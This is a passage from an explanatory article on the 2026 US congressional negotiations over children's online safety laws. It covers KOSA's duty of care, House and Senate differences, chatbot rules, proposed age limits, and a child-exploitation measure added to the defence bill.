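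The same day, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected. Paul accepted that the sponsors wanted to protect children but called their bill "a Pandora's box of unintended consequences", according to *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He said the duty of care would inevitably lead to "the stifling of First Amendment protected speech", and that parental guidance was a better way to protect children.

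Blumenthal must have expected Paul to object, because Paul had voted against KOSA in 2024. A request like this takes only a few minutes and puts the opponent on record. The objection is little evidence of whether the bill could pass in an ordinary vote, since KOSA had enough cosponsors to end a filibuster.

KOSA's immediate problem was getting time on the Senate floor. Despite his promise to the bereaved parents in May, Cruz could only ask Thune for that time.

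KOSA and the NO FAKES Act had been central to the package Blackburn negotiated with the White House. Two Republican senators blocked the bills on the same day, both citing free speech. A combined package might well have met the same objections, as well as the dispute over state laws.

### What still separates the House and Senate

Even if Thune had scheduled KOSA, the House would still have had to accept the duty of care. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) described the duty as the largest gap between the two chambers' bills, with members on each side calling it a red line. The House's KIDS Act lacks the duty, and EDUCAUSE Review's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* predicted that this omission would draw scrutiny in the Senate.

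Negotiators could compromise, for example by creating a duty of care that covers only the four kinds of harm in the House bill. A company could then be liable for recommending a drug dealer's account to a 16-year-old, but not for recommending videos about extreme dieting.

This would remove the parts of the duty that worry free speech groups most, because a company can act against drug dealers without deciding which discussions of depression are harmful. But it would also give up much of what KOSA's sponsors want, including protection against eating disorders and compulsive use, so Blackburn and Blumenthal might reasonably object that too little was left.

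Cruz has already accepted a narrow duty of this kind in the CHATBOT Act, covering obscene material and suicide. House Republicans might not accept the same approach for social media, but Cruz's acceptance makes their disagreement with the Senate look more like one about which harms to include.

The chambers are closer on state laws. The 40 state attorneys general who endorsed the Senate's KOSA in February also opposed its House counterpart, according to Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*. The House has since agreed to let states have stronger protections for minors. If negotiators kept that concession, states with stricter social media rules could probably retain them under either bill. The harder dispute is whether to override state AI laws, which neither bill does.

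In June, Blumenthal and Cantwell also complained that the House's version of KOSA covered fewer platforms, Broadband Breakfast reported. This should be easier to settle than the duty of care because negotiators can add or remove categories of platform one at a time.

This argument is mostly about social media, but it is also holding up the rules for chatbots. The House put its chatbot rules inside the KIDS Act, so to approve them alone, the Senate would have to pass a separate chatbot bill, or remove the act's other titles and send it back to the House. Either way, senators would have to agree to pass chatbot rules without KOSA.

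There is little evidence that the two chambers were negotiating in the autumn. Erin Houchin, the Indiana Republican behind the House's chatbot rules, was asked on 9 October whether talks were under way during the recess and said, "Not to my knowledge." She knew that staff from the House Energy and Commerce Committee had met their Senate counterparts on several issues, and guessed that children's online safety was "probably one of them".

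### The proposal for a minimum age of 16

Houchin and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted any final package to include a minimum age for social media. In September they introduced a bill that would ban accounts for users under 16 and make platforms delete those users' accounts and personal data. Houchin also wanted platforms to get parents' consent for older teenagers, Roll Call reported.

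Houchin's own committee had already declined to go that far. Early in September it took up an earlier bill of hers that banned under-16s, but replaced the ban with a requirement that platforms get parental consent before processing the data of a user under 16. This comes close to requiring consent for an account, since a social network can't run one without processing data. Unlike the ban, it would let a parent allow a 14-year-old to have an account.

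A minimum age could make the duty of care less important on social media. KOSA protects users under 17, so if nobody under 16 had an account, the duty would mainly protect 16-year-olds and younger children who got past the ban or watched without an account. House Republicans might then find the duty easier to accept or argue that it was no longer needed. The duty would still matter for online games, messaging and video streaming, which KOSA also covers.

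The idea also has some appeal in the Senate. Cruz's Kids Off Social Media Act would set a minimum age of 13, so the negotiation could be partly about which age to choose. But a ban at 16 is harder to enforce without age checks, since many 15-year-olds would claim to be older, and more age checks would strengthen the opposition from senators like Paul.

Another Auchincloss bill could help with this weakness, which almost all the children's bills share. It would require app stores to send apps "age signals" and let parents stop their children from downloading an app. If a mother had set up her 12-year-old's phone with his real age, the store could pass his age to a chatbot app, and the company could no longer plausibly say it thought he was 21. The bill would do less for a child using a parent's old phone or a website.

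A House subcommittee approved the app store bill in December 2025, but the full committee left it out of the KIDS Act. Houchin and Auchincloss were therefore asking to add provisions that their House colleagues had already considered and removed. Neither provision resolved the dispute over the duty of care.

### The annual defence bill

The best remaining chance for children's safety legislation in 2026 was the National Defense Authorization Act, the must-pass defence bill. By 15 October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

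A month later, a manager's amendment to the Senate version included a children's measure, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). A manager's amendment combines changes proposed by the senators in charge of a bill, so a measure in it doesn't need its own vote. The children's measure came from a bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms, and would penalize certain platforms that fail to report child sexual abuse material.

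A victim would have to show that the platform promoted or facilitated the abuse intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. This is harder to prove than a breach of KOSA's duty of care. Suppose a game's friend suggestions keep putting adult strangers in touch with 11-year-olds. If the company should have foreseen the danger but never looked into it, it may have failed to take reasonable care. A court would probably want evidence that the company knew of the risk, perhaps from repeated complaints by parents, and carried on anyway before calling it reckless.

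The higher standard makes the measure easier for opponents of KOSA to accept. The measure also concerns abuse that is already illegal, so it raises fewer questions about lawful speech. Unlike KOSA, it would let the families it covers sue under federal law instead of waiting for the FTC to act.

That right could still be hard to use, because many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to private arbitration. Hawley said Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, was using such terms to keep exploitation victims out of court. On 16 November he and Durbin introduced a second bill, which would stop companies from enforcing these terms when a minor has been harmed online.

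The next day their Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on Roblox. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, testified that a 2022 law had ended forced arbitration for victims of sexual assault, but that Roblox argued the law covered only "completed physical assault" and did not apply to platforms. She said a right to sue was "a right in name only" if it ended in secret arbitration.

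Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration was not a measure of its safety record. The company said it required age checks for chat, blocked images and video in chat, and gave users under 16 accounts with protective default settings. Requiring age checks goes further than KOSA would, but Roblox's reply doesn't answer the complaint about arbitration.

The measure on lawsuits was close to what Durbin and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, had sought on child sexual abuse material in amendments they filed in June. Their effort on sexually explicit deepfakes seems to have done less well. On 17 November, Paris Hilton and other advocates were still urging the House to take up the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate had passed in January and which would let people sue over AI-generated intimate images made without their consent. Their campaign for a separate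 House vote suggests they did not expect the defence bill to include it.

Mollenkamp did not mention KOSA, either chatbot bill or an override of state AI laws among the contents of the manager's amendment. Congressional leaders usually settle the final text of the defence bill in private, so they could still add these measures or drop the Hawley-Durbin measure during negotiations with the House.

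### What the elections change

Unfinished bills will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January, and the November elections could not change the Commerce Committee's leadership before then. Neither Cruz nor Cantwell was up for re-election. Cruz could remain chairman under a Republican majority, because his party lets senators lead a committee for six years and he began in 2025. A Democratic majority would most likely give the post to Cantwell, who held it from 2021 to 2025.

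Cantwell would probably take up KOSA sooner and be much less willing to combine it with preemption. She would still need Republican votes to end a filibuster and a House willing to pass the bill. House Republican leaders have resisted KOSA since 2024, so control of the House may matter more to the duty of care than who leads Cruz's committee.

Blackburn's Senate term runs until January 2031, so she would leave early only to become governor of Tennessee. The state inaugurates its governors in mid-January, so even if she won, she would stay in the Senate for the rest of this Congress. After she left, KOSA would need a new lead Republican sponsor. Blumenthal could reintroduce it, but without the colleague who had negotiated with both Cruz and the White House. Tennessee's governor fills vacant Senate seats until the next election, so Blackburn might be able to choose her own replacement.

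Durbin did not run again and will retire in January. He told the Roblox hearing that he had "a few weeks left" in the Senate and urged Congress to pass the defence bill, partly because of its protections for children. If the final text omits his measure, Hawley will have to start again with another Democrat.
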